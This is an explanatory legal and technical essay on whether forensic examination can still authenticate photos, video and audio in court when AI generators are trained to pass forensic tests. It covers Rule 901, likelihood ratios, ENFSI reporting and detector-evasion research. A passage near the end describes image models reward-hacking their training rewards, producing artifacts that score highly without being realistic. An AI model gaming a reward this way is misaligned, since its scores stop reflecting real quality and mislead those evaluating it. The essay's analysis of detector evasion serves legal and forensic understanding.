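# Can forensic examination authenticate media when AI generators are trained to pass it?

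## What courts mean by an authentic recording

Before a court lets a jury see a photograph or video, or hear a sound recording, the party offering it must authenticate it, which means giving some reason to think it is what that party says it is. Often an eyewitness provides that reason. Sometimes an expert does, by comparing the item's properties with those of exemplars, which are items known to be genuine, and reporting a match. Expert comparison works only if a fake would differ from the exemplars in some property the expert can check. AI models now produce images, video and audio, and their developers can train them to reproduce the properties that experts check. Whether expert comparison still works on the output of such models depends partly on engineering, and also on what "authentic" covers and how much proof the law demands.

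In a hypothetical federal lawsuit, a woman offers a 40-second phone video that she says shows her business partner threatening her. He says it is a deepfake, meaning AI-generated or AI-altered media presented as a genuine recording. She is the video's proponent, and he is its opponent.

### Three claims in one word

When the woman calls her video authentic, she could mean that a camera recorded it, that nobody altered it afterwards, or that it shows the event she says it shows. One of these can be true while another is false, but usually nobody needs to separate them because all three are true or the dispute concerns only one.

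Suppose the man was acting in a sketch the two of them filmed for an office party, and he delivered his lines convincingly. The file has not changed since it was recorded. An examiner who searched it for traces of AI generation would correctly find none, even though the man never made a real threat.

Or suppose the original ran for two minutes, and in the part before the 40-second clip begins, the man explains that he is about to repeat what a creditor said to him. Every frame of the clip came from a camera and the conversation took place, but the cut is misleading. A separate rule, Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence as published by the U.S. Courts, lets the opponent demand any other part of a statement that in fairness ought to come in at the same time. That helps the man only if the rest of the recording still exists. Recordings are also rarely unaltered in the strict sense, since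 messaging apps routinely recompress the videos people send. Even so, a copy that accurately reproduces the original is generally as admissible as the original, unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity.

The last case is real footage with a false date. The man did threaten his partner, but three years ago, in a quarrel they later settled. She tells the court it happened last March. Nobody altered the file, but the video does not show the event she claims.

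Someone who alleges a deepfake either denies that a camera recorded the scene or claims that the recording was altered. Examining the pixels and sound can address both questions. It is much less useful for detecting a staged scene or a false date, for which a court needs witnesses and records.

American courts disagree about which of these claims a proponent has to support. Johnson (2025), in *What Authentication Requires*, traces the disagreement to the phrase "what the proponent claims it is" in Rule 901, the authentication rule. He reads most courts as requiring proof of every fact on which the item's relevance depends, whether or not the proponent's witness asserted it. In 2010, for example, a California appeals court considered a photograph of a woman flashing a gang sign. A detective testified that he had downloaded it from her MySpace page, but the court held this insufficient because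 nothing showed that the picture was an accurate depiction. Other courts require proof only of what the proponent actually asserts. In a 2018 murder case, *People v. Walker*, another California appeals court accepted photographs of the defendant holding guns as "gun photos found on defendant's phone", although his lawyer objected that the prosecution had not shown that the guns were real.

Johnson favors the narrower reading, drawing on a 1980 antitrust ruling about company diaries. The judge treated authentication as a question of whether the diaries were genuine, meaning that the officers had written them, and left the accuracy of the entries to the ordinary law of relevance. Under this reading, if police had found the video on the man's own phone, its proponent could authenticate it just by showing that it came from there, which would be easy. The proponent would not have to show, as part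 of authentication, that the man ever spoke those words, which is the disputed point.

Whether an item is authentic depends on what it is claimed to be. Johnson gives the example of a thief who pays for a bicycle with a forged gift certificate. The prosecutor offers the certificate as a forgery, so it is authentic evidence because it is not a real gift certificate. Similarly, if the man sued his partner for fabricating the video, he could offer the same file as a deepfake, and it would be authentic if a computer had made it. In each case the claim is about the item's origin, which nobody can determine from its appearance alone.

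### A low threshold

Rule 901(a) requires the proponent to produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what she claims. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court explained that the same phrase in a neighbouring rule requires the judge to look at all the evidence and decide whether a jury could reasonably find the fact more likely than not. The judge does not have to think the video is probably authentic. Even a judge who suspects that the phone video is fake should hold that the woman has authenticated it if a reasonable jury could find it authentic.

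Some specialists state the test more strictly than the rule does. Dalal, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfakes in Court*, say the proponent must show that the item is more likely than not what the proponent claims. They call even this stricter version a low bar.

The drafters set the standard at that level because they saw authentication as a branch of relevance. Their notes, reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011), place it under Rule 104(b), which covers evidence whose relevance depends on some further fact. Berman (2026), in *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead*, quotes the standard illustration from 1972, in which a letter offered as Y's admission proves nothing unless Y wrote or authorised it. Jurors can decide whether Y did, and they will ignore the letter if they find that Y did not.

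The federal committee that maintains the evidence rules has proposed rewriting Rule 104(b) to remove the concept of conditional relevance, which it considers confusing. The proposal is open for public comment from August 14, 2026 to February 15, 2027 (U.S. Courts, 2026). It would not change the standard for authenticating recordings, because Rule 901(a) would keep its wording and the committee's draft note treats the new phrase in Rule 104(b), "could reasonably find", as equivalent to the current wording.

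That draft note, attached for publication to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), also says the committee accepts lower thresholds on some questions because a jury can settle the contested fact as well as a judge can, and there is little or no risk that the evidence will mislead the jury. Both reasons seem sound for a letter but much weaker for a convincing video of a man making a threat. A draft Rule 901(c) would raise the standard where an opponent produces real evidence of AI fabrication.

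California's evidence code sets nearly the same test as Rule 901(a). Section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act similarly requires evidence "capable of supporting a finding" that an electronic document is what it purports to be.

### Routes to authentication

Rule 901(b) lists ten ways to clear the bar and presents them as examples only. Four matter for recordings.

The simplest route is a witness with knowledge, who testifies that the item is what the proponent claims. The woman could say that she was in the room and that the video shows what happened. If a colleague held the phone, he could say so. This route requires little evidence. Daniel Capra, a law professor and the committee's reporter, told its May 2026 meeting that under current law a proponent facing a credible deepfake charge could answer with a witness who "recognizes" the people in the video. That would be enough to send the video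 to the jury, according to the minutes attached to Furman's report. A good deepfake of the man would also look like him, so recognising him is weak evidence that a camera recorded him.

The rule provides for expert comparison by allowing either an expert or the jury itself to compare the disputed item with an authenticated specimen. Here the specimens might be undisputed recordings of the man's voice, or other videos from the same phone. Common-law courts were once wary of this technique for handwriting. When England relaxed its restrictions in the Common Law Procedure Act of 1854, it allowed only specimens "proved to the satisfaction of the judge to be genuine". The American drafters dropped that safeguard. They explained in their notes, as reprinted by the U.S. Government Publishing Office, that courts imposed no such requirement when experts or juries compared bullets, and they saw no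 reason to keep one for handwriting. The ordinary low standard therefore applies to the specimen as well as the disputed item. A comparison could go ahead with a fake among the reference recordings, because the judge need not be persuaded that they are genuine.

A proponent can also rely on distinctive characteristics, which the rule describes as "appearance, contents, substance, internal patterns", and the like, taken together with the circumstances. The drafters had in mind a letter that reveals facts known only to its supposed author, or one that plainly answers an earlier letter. If the man in the video mentions a debt that only the two partners knew about, that counts, and the chipped mug on his desk might too. The strength of such details depends on who else could have known them, and in this lawsuit the partner he accuses of faking the video knew all of them.

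The remaining route is evidence that a process or system "produces an accurate result". The drafters' examples were X-rays and computers. The provision seems well suited to digital recordings, but parties seldom rely on it. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, found nineteen federal opinions on the provision between January 2020 and April 2026. The proponent had used it to authenticate the evidence in only two, and thirteen of the nineteen also mentioned a witness with knowledge. Written opinions are a small sample of what happens in trial courts, so parties may use the provision more often than this suggests. It also has a more basic limit in a deepfake dispute, because proof that a certain model of phone records accurately doesn't help the woman until something ties this file to such a phone.

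### Judge, jury and expert

The judge and jury answer different questions about authenticity, and the judge goes first. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides whether evidence is admissible, normally by the preponderance standard, meaning more likely than not. For authenticity, the judge applies a weaker test and decides only whether a reasonable jury *could* accept the proponent's claim. The judge may still exclude the video on other grounds, for instance under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof.

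If the judge admits the video, the jury decides whether it *is* authentic. Rule 104(e) preserves each side's right to present evidence about its weight and credibility to the jury, so the man can testify that he never said those words, cross-examine his partner about where the file came from, and call his own expert.

Expert testimony is harder to admit. Rule 702 requires the witness to be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party calling the witness must also show the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. A 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not" because, as Furman recounts, many courts and litigants had been treating these requirements as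 questions for the jury.

Under the weak test, the woman can get her video before the jury on her own testimony. If she chooses to support it with a forensic examiner, the examiner's method has to meet the strong test, Rule 702. The same rule applies to the man. If he calls an expert to testify that the video is AI-generated, the expert must persuade the judge that the method for detecting such videos works. A method with a good record against older fakes may not have one against fakes whose makers trained a model to pass it.

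### Generators, discriminators and detectors

A generator is an AI model that learns from large numbers of real examples to produce new images, video, audio or text that resemble them. Someone can type a description to get a picture, or supply a short sample of a person's voice to get speech in that voice. Dalal and colleagues reported in 2024 that less than a minute of audio was enough. They describe how the image model Stable Diffusion, for example, makes a picture without recording a scene through a lens. It compresses an existing picture into a much smaller representation, adds random noise, removes the noise imperfectly, and expands the result into a different picture.

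A discriminator is a second model that some developers train alongside a generator to distinguish real items from generated ones. The training procedure uses its results to adjust the generator so that the next batch is harder to detect. Dalal and colleagues write that the first images are little better than random dots, and that the cycle may run thousands or millions of times, until the discriminator can no longer improve at detecting fakes. This training ends before anyone makes the video that ends up in court. Not every generator has a discriminator, since diffusion models can learn without one.

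A detector is a tool that scores a finished item as real or AI-generated. A forensic examiner might run one on the phone video and report the score. Detectors can work much like discriminators internally, and people mix up the two words. When Capra told the committee in May 2026 that even the companies building AI tools could not find a reliable "discriminator", he was talking about detectors. A discriminator's verdicts help train the generator, whereas a detector's score goes to an examiner, and perhaps a jury, after the item exists. This distinction disappears if someone uses a detector's scores to train a generator.

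## Why matching properties count as proof of origin

An examiner who compares the phone video with exemplars measures the file as it is today. The court wants to know how the file came into being, which is a fact about the past, so some argument has to connect the two. Let F stand for whatever property the examiner checks, such as a pattern of noise that phone cameras usually leave in a picture. The argument then runs:

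1. Genuine items usually have F.
2. Fakes rarely have F.
3. This item has F.

Therefore this item is probably genuine.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that fakes rarely have F, because F is evidence of a camera only to the extent that other origins would rarely produce it. Genuine phone videos usually have a soundtrack, and so does this one, but nobody would call it authentic for that reason, because fakes have soundtracks too.

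The comparison that Rule 901 describes does not test this claim. Testing exemplars shows the examiner how often genuine items have F, and testing the disputed video shows whether it has F. To learn how often fakes have F, the examiner needs a collection of known fakes, or at least some knowledge of how people make them. An expert who testifies only that the noise is "consistent with" a phone camera has not addressed how often fakes have such noise.

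Targeted training, which means adjusting a generator to pass a particular forensic test or match a measured property, makes F common among fakes. Genuine videos still have F as often as before. An examiner who finds F in the phone video has measured correctly, and a colleague could reproduce the result. But the result would not support the conclusion that the video is genuine, and the measurements would not reveal this problem.

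### Putting a number on a match

The likelihood ratio expresses how much a finding should count. It is the probability of the finding if the item is genuine, divided by its probability if the item is fake:

likelihood ratio = P(F | genuine) ÷ P(F | fake)

The odds that an item is genuine after it is found to have F are the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio. If 95% of genuine items have F and 1% of fakes do, the ratio is 95, and someone who began at even odds should now think the item 99% likely to be genuine. If training the generator raises the share of fakes with F from 1% to 90%, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and the same person should think the item 51% likely to be genuine.

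These figures are invented, and the even odds are assumed. A different base rate of fakes would change both percentages but neither ratio. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2015) guideline on reporting forensic findings gives a sample scale for putting such ratios into words. A ratio between 10 and 100 counts as "moderate support", one between 2 and 10 as "weak support", and a ratio of 1 as no help. On that scale, training has lowered F from the top of the moderate band to below the weak band. A discriminator in effect estimates this ratio, so training a generator against one tends to push the ratio towards 1.

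More matches do not easily make up the loss. If properties are independent, their ratios multiply, so 85 matching properties with a ratio of 1.06 each would restore a total of about 95. But a genuine item has each property only 95% of the time, so it would typically lack about four of the 85. Each missing property would halve the total, leaving a ratio of about 5. The properties are also probably not independent, since a generator that has learned one feature of camera noise has probably learned related ones. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper about AI-generated false positives in science, argues that generated artifacts do not provide evidence in proportion to their number. Collecting more findings of the same kind adds no evidence when they are equally probable under either hypothesis.

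### When the property is missing

The examiner may also look for F and not find it. Before training, 99% of fakes and 5% of genuine items lacked F, so its absence favoured "fake" by about 20 to 1. After training, only 10% of fakes lack it, so its absence favours "fake" by 2 to 1.

Optimists about forensic examination often reply that anomalies still expose fakes, even if a clean result proves nothing. The arithmetic partly supports this. In the table, 95% of genuine items have F, while the share of fakes that have it varies.

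| Share of fakes with F | If the item has F | If the item lacks F |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 to 1 for genuine | 20 to 1 for fake |
| 10% | 9.5 to 1 for genuine | 18 to 1 for fake |
| 50% | 1.9 to 1 for genuine | 10 to 1 for fake |
| 90% | 1.06 to 1 for genuine | 2 to 1 for fake |
| 99% | 1.04 to 1 for fake | 5 to 1 for genuine |

When the share of fakes with F rises from 1% to 10%, a match becomes a tenth as strong as evidence, but the share of fakes without F falls only from 99% to 90%. If training half succeeds, a match is nearly worthless, while a missing F still favours "fake" by 10 to 1. So for a while an examiner can lose the ability to vouch for genuine items but keep much of the ability to catch fakes.

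A missing F also becomes less useful for detecting fakes as more fakes have F. When 90% of fakes have it, an examiner who relies on its absence misses nine in ten. In the last row, a generator reproduces F more consistently than real cameras do, so a missing F becomes evidence that the item is genuine.

The reply also depends on genuine items rarely showing the anomaly. Suppose a messaging app's recompression strips F from 40% of the genuine videos sent through it. Even against an untrained generator, a missing F would then favour "fake" by only about 2.5 to 1. Against a generator that reproduces F 90% of the time, a missing F would favour "genuine" by 4 to 1. To avoid mistaking the app's effect for a sign of fakery, an examiner would need exemplars that had been through the same app.

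Some anomalies are so strange that this hardly matters. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) describes two deepfakes from the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In one, Volodymyr Zelensky's head sat off-centre on his neck and was a different colour from it. In the other, Vladimir Putin's teeth popped in and out of view. Genuine recordings almost never look like that, so either flaw was close to conclusive evidence of a fake. But anyone could see these flaws, and a developer would want to fix them. Habgood-Coote accepts that the poor quality of existing fakes does not rule out undetectable ones soon, though he took it as a sign of how hard they were to make.

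### Fallis on what videos are worth

The philosopher Don Fallis applied the same reasoning to ordinary viewers, arguing that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry, including genuine ones. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) explains the argument using Fallis's comparison with snakes. Venomous coral snakes have bright bands, and so do some harmless king snakes that look very similar. Where these king snakes are common, bright bands are weaker evidence of venom, even though the coral snakes have not changed.

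*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022) defines the measure formally. A signal R carries the information that S if R is more probable when S is true than when S is false. The ratio of those two probabilities gives the amount of information and has the same form as the likelihood ratio. In the paper's illustration, a video of a politician committing a crime has a 0.9 probability of being true before deepfakes and 0.5 afterwards. If the probability of the crime was 0.5 before anyone saw the video, the ratio is 9 before deepfakes and 1 afterwards.

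However, Fallis's ratio differs from a forensic examiner's. Fallis is concerned with whether the event happened, so a video of a sketch at an office party would count as misleading even though a camera recorded it. The number of fakes also affects the two ratios differently. As fakes multiply, a video of something that never happened becomes more likely to turn up, which lowers Fallis's ratio. The examiner's ratio depends on what *share* of fakes have F. If people made ten times as many fakes, all as crude as before, finding F would be just as strong evidence, although the odds before the test would be worse.

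Harris adds that a fake does this damage only if it convinces the viewer. King snakes make bright bands less informative to a novice, but perhaps not to a specialist who can tell the species apart. Courts call forensic examiners because they are supposed to have this kind of expertise. Training a generator to pass their tests removes that advantage, because the generator learns to reproduce the properties they check.

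Harris concludes that the harm fakes do depends on how prone an environment is to contain them. Fakes can do harm even if none exist. Suppose a politician's opponents were about to fake a video of him using a slur, and dropped the plan only because a real one surfaced. Viewers who believe the real video came close to being fooled. But if the mere ability to fake something were enough, nobody could learn anything from a photograph, since plenty of people can doctor one convincingly. How prone an environment is to contain fakes depends partly on their content, because a faked slur is more of a threat than a faked platitude. In the lawsuit, it therefore matters whether the woman had the means and a reason to fake this particular video.

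Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes make videos somewhat less informative but doubt that the loss is serious. They compare photography with animal signals, which stay mostly reliable despite mimics. One reason is that the sender and receiver often both benefit from honesty. Cheating may also harm the sender more than honesty does, or bring punishment. And some signals are hard to fake because of how the sender is built. Funnel-web spiders, for instance, compete for webs by vibrating them. The vibration reveals a spider's weight, and a spider more than about 10% lighter than its rival retreats. A researcher could make the lighter spider win only by putting a weight on its back.

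I would not extend this optimism to litigation. The argument is about photographs and videos as a whole, most of which come from people with no reason to deceive. Parties to a lawsuit have opposing interests, and a court that believes a fake threat may ruin someone, whereas believing a fake cat video, Atencia-Linares and Artiga's example, does little harm. Forgers can still be punished, but only if they are caught. The properties examiners check are useful for the same reason as the spider's vibration, and training a generator to reproduce them is like putting a weight on the spider's back. Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that the signal could lose its value if fakes became as easy to produce as honest images. In 2022 they could point out that a convincing deepfake took editing skill, considerable time and a lot of good source footage.

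Habgood-Coote objects to the idea that deepfakes change the kind of evidence recordings provide. He reads Fallis as describing a "merely quantitative" loss, and thinks recordings were never as trustworthy as the alarm about deepfakes implies. After the Paris Commune fell in 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert sold montages of its supposed atrocities. He posed actors, replaced their heads with those of real Communards, and labelled the montages with dates and names. In the 1930s a historian still took them for real photographs of staged events. Habgood-Coote argues that people can rely on recordings when those who make and distribute them follow suitable norms, as press photographers did once their profession turned against faking.

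The history shows that, contrary to some claims, people have faced this problem before. But a quantitative loss can still be large, and a fall from 95 to 1.06 leaves an examiner with almost nothing to report. Professional norms also don't help much with a video that one party to a dispute shot on her own phone. Habgood-Coote's argument gives a court more reason to ask who made and handled a recording than to trust a match.

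### Fake, but made how?

Two experts could test the phone video, agree that it has F, and correctly report different ratios because they compared "a camera recorded it" with different alternatives. The ratio is 95 if the alternative is "an ordinary generator made it" and 1.06 if the alternative is "a generator trained on this test made it".

For this reason ENFSI requires an expert who reports the strength of a finding to state the alternative. The expert must consider at least one pair of competing propositions, usually one from each party's account. If nobody can suggest an alternative, the expert should say plainly that the report does not assess the value of the findings. *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science*, a primer for lawyers by Champod, Biedermann and colleagues, uses the example of a broken window to explain why a statement that considers only one version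 of events is unbalanced and may mislead.

Under the guideline, experts should also report how probable the findings are if each proposition is true, not how probable each proposition is. An examiner may therefore testify that F is 95 times as probable if the video is genuine, but not that the video is 99% likely to be genuine, because that probability also depends on the odds before the test.

According to the guideline, a likelihood ratio "says nothing about propositions other than the two that were considered", and both of those could be false. A ratio of 95 against an ordinary generator therefore would not address a claim by the man that his partner used a generator trained on this test. If he first makes that claim after the expert has reported, the expert must re-evaluate the findings.

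Experts also have some room to choose the alternative proposition, and their choice can make the evidence look stronger than it is. ENFSI warns them to pick the propositions most relevant to the case, not those that produce the largest ratio. The ratio for "a generator made it" depends on which generators the expert has in mind. Suppose one fake in a hundred comes from a generator trained on this test, and the rest come from ordinary ones. With the earlier figures, about 1.9% of all fakes then have F, and the ratio drops from 95 to 50. If one fake in ten comes from a trained generator, the ratio drops to 9.6. An expert who has tested only ordinary generators would still report 95.

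An opponent could abuse this by proposing a generator trained on whatever test the expert uses. At the extreme, the opponent could propose a fake that no test could expose. That goes further than the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "perfect fake", which nobody can tell from the original merely by looking. ENFSI distinguishes propositions from explanations, which people devise after seeing the findings and which may be "speculative or fanciful". A claim of targeted training deserves more weight if the test is public, if generators trained on it are available, and if the woman could have used one. These are facts about the case that cannot be established from the noise in the video.

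Under ENFSI's procedure, the expert should estimate how probable each possible result is under each proposition before examining anything, and should warn the client if the examination is unlikely to help. If a generator reproduces F 90% of the time, the expert can foresee a ratio of 1.06 in favor of authenticity if the video has F, and 2 to 1 in favor of generation if it does not. Neither result would justify much expense.

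The expert often will not know the 90% figure. If the alleged generator is private, there may be no sample of its output to test. Under the guideline, experts may rely on experience or on experiments designed for the case if they disclose which they used. The guideline also suggests trying a range of probabilities to see how much the ratio changes. Here it could range from 95 down to about 1. An expert who cannot justify any probability in the range tried may still report that the video has F, but under the guideline cannot say how strongly this supports either party.

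## How generators come to have the properties experts check

How often fakes have a given property depends on how developers trained the generators. When people say that AI "is trained to look real", they could be describing any of three quite different processes, only one of which involves a forensic test.

A generator can acquire a property as a by-product of fitting real data. To train a diffusion model, a developer adds random noise to real pictures and has the model estimate what was added. The estimates improve as the model learns what real pictures look like. If photographs usually have slightly soft edges, learning this improves the estimates, so the generated pictures tend to have soft edges too. The developer doesn't need to know that examiners check edges. But a property that barely affects the estimates may never show up in the output.

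In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator is trained against a discriminator and learns to remove whatever differences from real media the discriminator detects. The developer still doesn't specify any property, but the discriminator may find the one an examiner uses.

Targeted training includes a specific test or property in the generator's objective. Researchers have mostly done this to make pictures look better, not to deceive courts.

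### What today's generators use

Legal writing often describes only adversarial training. *Challenging the Foundations of "Deepfake" Evidence* (Edwards, 2025), a guide for Wisconsin lawyers, says that deepfakes use two algorithms, "a generator and a discriminator", which together make up a generative adversarial network (GAN). That is out of date as a general account. *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes image generation as having moved from GANs to diffusion models. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) lists the current threats as diffusion models, autoregressive models (which build a picture piece by piece) and editing tools that follow written instructions. These editing tools redraw the whole picture even when the user asks for a small change, so an examiner has no pasted patch to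 find.

Multimodal language models, which handle both text and pictures, are a newer family of image generators. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf detectors perform differently on images from these models than on images from diffusion models.

Less is public about how video generators are trained. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, cite work that tunes both image and video models by reinforcement learning. In this method, a developer has a trained model make batches of output, scores each item with a "reward", and adjusts the model towards the higher-scoring items. The companies behind the leading video generators seldom disclose what their rewards measure, so outsiders usually can't rule out that one of them resembles a forensic test. Edwards's description fits speech better, because many voice systems still use a component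 trained against discriminators to produce the final sound wave.

Detectors often fail on images from a family of generators they weren't trained on. A lawyer who thinks every deepfake comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN) may accept an expert's test that was tried only on GAN images. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a standard detector on images from the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on real and on fake images, so guessing scores 50%. The detector scored 99.8% on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 50.0% on images from BigGAN, an older GAN.

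### What a discriminator estimates

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced adversarial networks in 2014. Their objective, which Mao and colleagues restate, is a contest over a single quantity:

min over G, max over D: E_real[log D(x)] + E_fake[log(1 − D(x))]

Here G is the generator, D(x) is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that item x is real, and E is an average over real or generated items. Training adjusts the discriminator to make the sum large, which it does by scoring real items near 1 and fakes near 0. The generator affects only the second term, and it makes that term smaller by producing items that score higher.

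Suppose the generator stays fixed for a moment. An item x turns up among real items with probability p_real(x) and among generated ones with probability p_fake(x), so it contributes

p_real(x) log D(x) + p_fake(x) log(1 − D(x))

to the sum. This is largest where its slope with respect to D(x) is zero, which happens when p_real(x)/D(x) = p_fake(x)/(1 − D(x)). Solving for D(x) gives the best possible discriminator:

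D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_fake(x))

and therefore

D(x) / (1 − D(x)) = p_real(x) / p_fake(x).

The right-hand side is the likelihood ratio for the whole item, whereas an examiner would compute it for one finding. A ratio of 95 corresponds to a discriminator score of about 0.99, and a ratio of 1.06 to a score of about 0.51. Training the generator raises the scores of fakes, and the process reaches equilibrium only when p_fake equals p_real for every item. The best discriminator then scores every item 0.5, and the ratio is 1.

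If a generator ever produced each possible item with the same probability as it has among real items, every property an examiner could measure would have a likelihood ratio of 1, including properties nobody had thought of yet. The probability that an item has a property is the total probability of all the items that have it, so it would be the same for real and generated items.

Actual training falls well short of this. A discriminator is a neural network of limited size and can overlook a property. Its "real" examples come from the developer's training collection, which may consist of shrunken pictures from the web. If those pictures had already lost the noise of the woman's phone, a discriminator trained on them could not train a generator to reproduce it. For years, GAN images carried a strong statistical trace that the discriminators had failed to remove, and examiners based tests on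 it.

### The frequency spectrum

A picture can be described as a sum of waves, from broad ones that capture the gradual change in brightness across a sky to fine ones that capture the pixel-by-pixel texture of cloth. Its frequency spectrum is the strength of each wave. In natural photographs, the strength falls off in a regular way towards the finest waves, but many GAN images from around 2020 lacked this pattern.

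Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, traced the problem to upsampling. An image generator starts from a small grid of numbers and enlarges it in steps, and one common way to double the grid is to insert a zero after every value. A flat row of pixels, 5 5 5 5, becomes 5 0 5 0 5 0 5 0, which is the finest stripe a row of that length can hold. The same thing happens to any row. If the original has N values a_j, with Fourier transform â_k, the transform of the stretched row is

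Σ a_j e^(−2πi·k·2j/2N) = Σ a_j e^(−2πi·kj/N) = â_k, for k = 0, …, 2N − 1.

Since â_k repeats after N steps, the new spectrum contains the old one twice. The extra copy is fine detail that corresponds to nothing in the picture. Later layers of the generator have to smooth it away, but the small filters then in common use could not remove it completely. Another common method, which fills the gaps by averaging the neighbouring values, left too little fine detail in experiments with a single upsampling step.

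Durall and colleagues turned the trace into a test by averaging each picture's spectrum over all directions, which reduces it to one curve, and giving the curves to a simple classifier. The classifier separated real from generated faces with 100% accuracy on two collections, using only 20 labelled pictures on one of them, and reached 90% on a collection of deepfake videos. They also reported that the trace did not depend on the generator's architecture. *Are GAN generated images easy to detect?* (2021) describes related tests by other researchers, including one that looked for peaks left by upsampling and another that used a neural network trained on whole spectra. An expert relying on Durall's test in 2020 therefore had good support for the premise that fakes rarely have a natural spectrum.

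The same paper also proposed a method that removes that support, which adds a penalty to the training objective that grows as a generated picture's curve departs from the average curve of real pictures. This is targeted training, though the stated aim was to improve the generator. With the penalty and some changes to the generator's final layers, the curves of generated faces closely matched the real ones, and training became more stable. Jung and Keuper (2020), in *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation*, replaced the fixed penalty with a second discriminator that looks only at the spectrum. They reported that the resulting images were "harder to detect by this cue", a claim that covers only the spectrum.

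*A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung, 2021) then showed that the trace could disappear without either method. Changing only the generator's last upsampling step, with the same training objective, made the spectrum match that of real pictures in 22 of 24 experiments, at comparable image quality.

One published detector used three numbers from the high-frequency end of the spectrum, and its developers claimed up to 99.2% accuracy. It caught between 68% and 99.9% of fake faces from generators that kept the zero-inserting step, but fewer than 0.5% of those from the altered generators. At a detection rate of 99.9%, a verdict of "genuine" could have a likelihood ratio of up to about 1,000. At 0.5%, the ratio cannot exceed 1.005, even if the detector never mistakes a real image for a fake.

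Chandrasegaran and colleagues also noticed that the code released with the spectral penalty already included the same kind of change to the last upsampling step. That change alone gave them matching spectra, so the penalty may have contributed little. This is worse for an examiner than a successful attack would be, because a design habit had produced the property that researchers described as common to all such generators. Any developer could have dropped that habit for unrelated reasons, and the test would have failed although nobody had trained against it.

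The result was still narrow. The altered generators no longer showed the one property the detector measured, but a test of another property might have detected the same pictures.

Detectors still use upsampling traces. In *EviDet*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that diffusion models upsample too, and that the traces often carry over from one generator to another. But they argue that a test for one fixed form of the trace gets worse as soon as developers change the upsampling method or add more processing after it. On a benchmark of five recent generators, an older frequency-based detector called FreqNet averaged 66.3% accuracy, and only 57.1% on images from Flux.1. Cao and colleagues similarly found that NPR, a detector built on upsampling traces, averaged 61.9% balanced accuracy across seven benchmarks.

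Zhang and colleagues do much better with their own detector, which combines resampling traces with features from a large general-purpose vision model and reaches 97.7% on the benchmark's unseen generators. The trace therefore still helps when combined with other evidence, at least against generators that nobody has trained to hide it. However, Giakoumoglou and colleagues note that routine resizing and compression also destroy high-frequency traces.

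### Detectors as a reward

A spectral penalty targets one property that somebody has identified. Since 2025 researchers have also used whole detectors as training rewards, which lets a generator learn to avoid whatever the detector responds to, even if nobody knows what that is.

A higher score from the detector used in training is weak evidence of a more realistic picture. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined image models tuned on rewards for beauty, human preference and fidelity to the prompt. With every type of reward, the models came to produce unrealistic artifacts that still scored highly. A generator rewarded for passing a detector might likewise find a quirk that fools that one detector but makes the picture easier for every other examiner to catch. The useful evidence comes from tests the generator was not trained against.

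To remove the greasy skin and plastic look of AI portraits, Ye and colleagues tuned a diffusion model, FLUX.1-dev, using two detectors as rewards. Forensic-Chat detects visible flaws such as over-smooth skin or malformed hands, while OmniAID responds to statistical traces such as abnormal noise. A third reward kept the pictures faithful to the prompt. They then scored the results with both detectors and with two models not used in training: Effort, a specialist detector, and GPT-5, a general-purpose model instructed to look for common artifacts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the picture is rated more likely to be real.

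| Judge | Used in training? | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat | Yes | 40.9 | 70.6 |
| OmniAID | Yes | 21.3 | 37.9 |
| Effort | No | 14.9 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5 | No | 43.0 | 92.8 |

The gain carried over to Effort, whose average rose by about 17 points, as much as OmniAID's, although the tuning had targeted only OmniAID. Tuning in general does not explain the rise, because Effort's average fell slightly when the researchers tuned the same model on either of two human-preference scores.

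However, the two unseen judges should not count equally, because Effort is the better stand-in for a forensic instrument. GPT-5 checked for flaws that a careful juror might notice, and those had largely gone. In head-to-head comparisons, it picked the generated picture over a real photograph 43% of the time, up from 13% before tuning. Effort still scored the average generated picture well below 50. Converting Effort's averages into likelihood ratios would also require knowing how it scores genuine photographs and how widely the scores vary.

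Mao and colleagues used adversarial training to tune a diffusion model that had originally learned without it. To stop the model from exploiting a fixed reward, they used a discriminator as the reward and kept retraining it to tell the model's pictures from a set of high-quality reference images. In one version, human evaluators preferred the tuned model's pictures to the original's on aesthetics 72.4% of the time.

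For forensic purposes, the choice of reference images matters more than that figure. The reference images came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so the discriminator's ratio compared one AI model's output with another's. Driving the ratio to 1 would make the pictures resemble Qwen-Image's, but there is no particular reason it would give them the properties of camera photographs. An expert who hears that a generator "was trained against a discriminator" should ask which images were used as the real examples.

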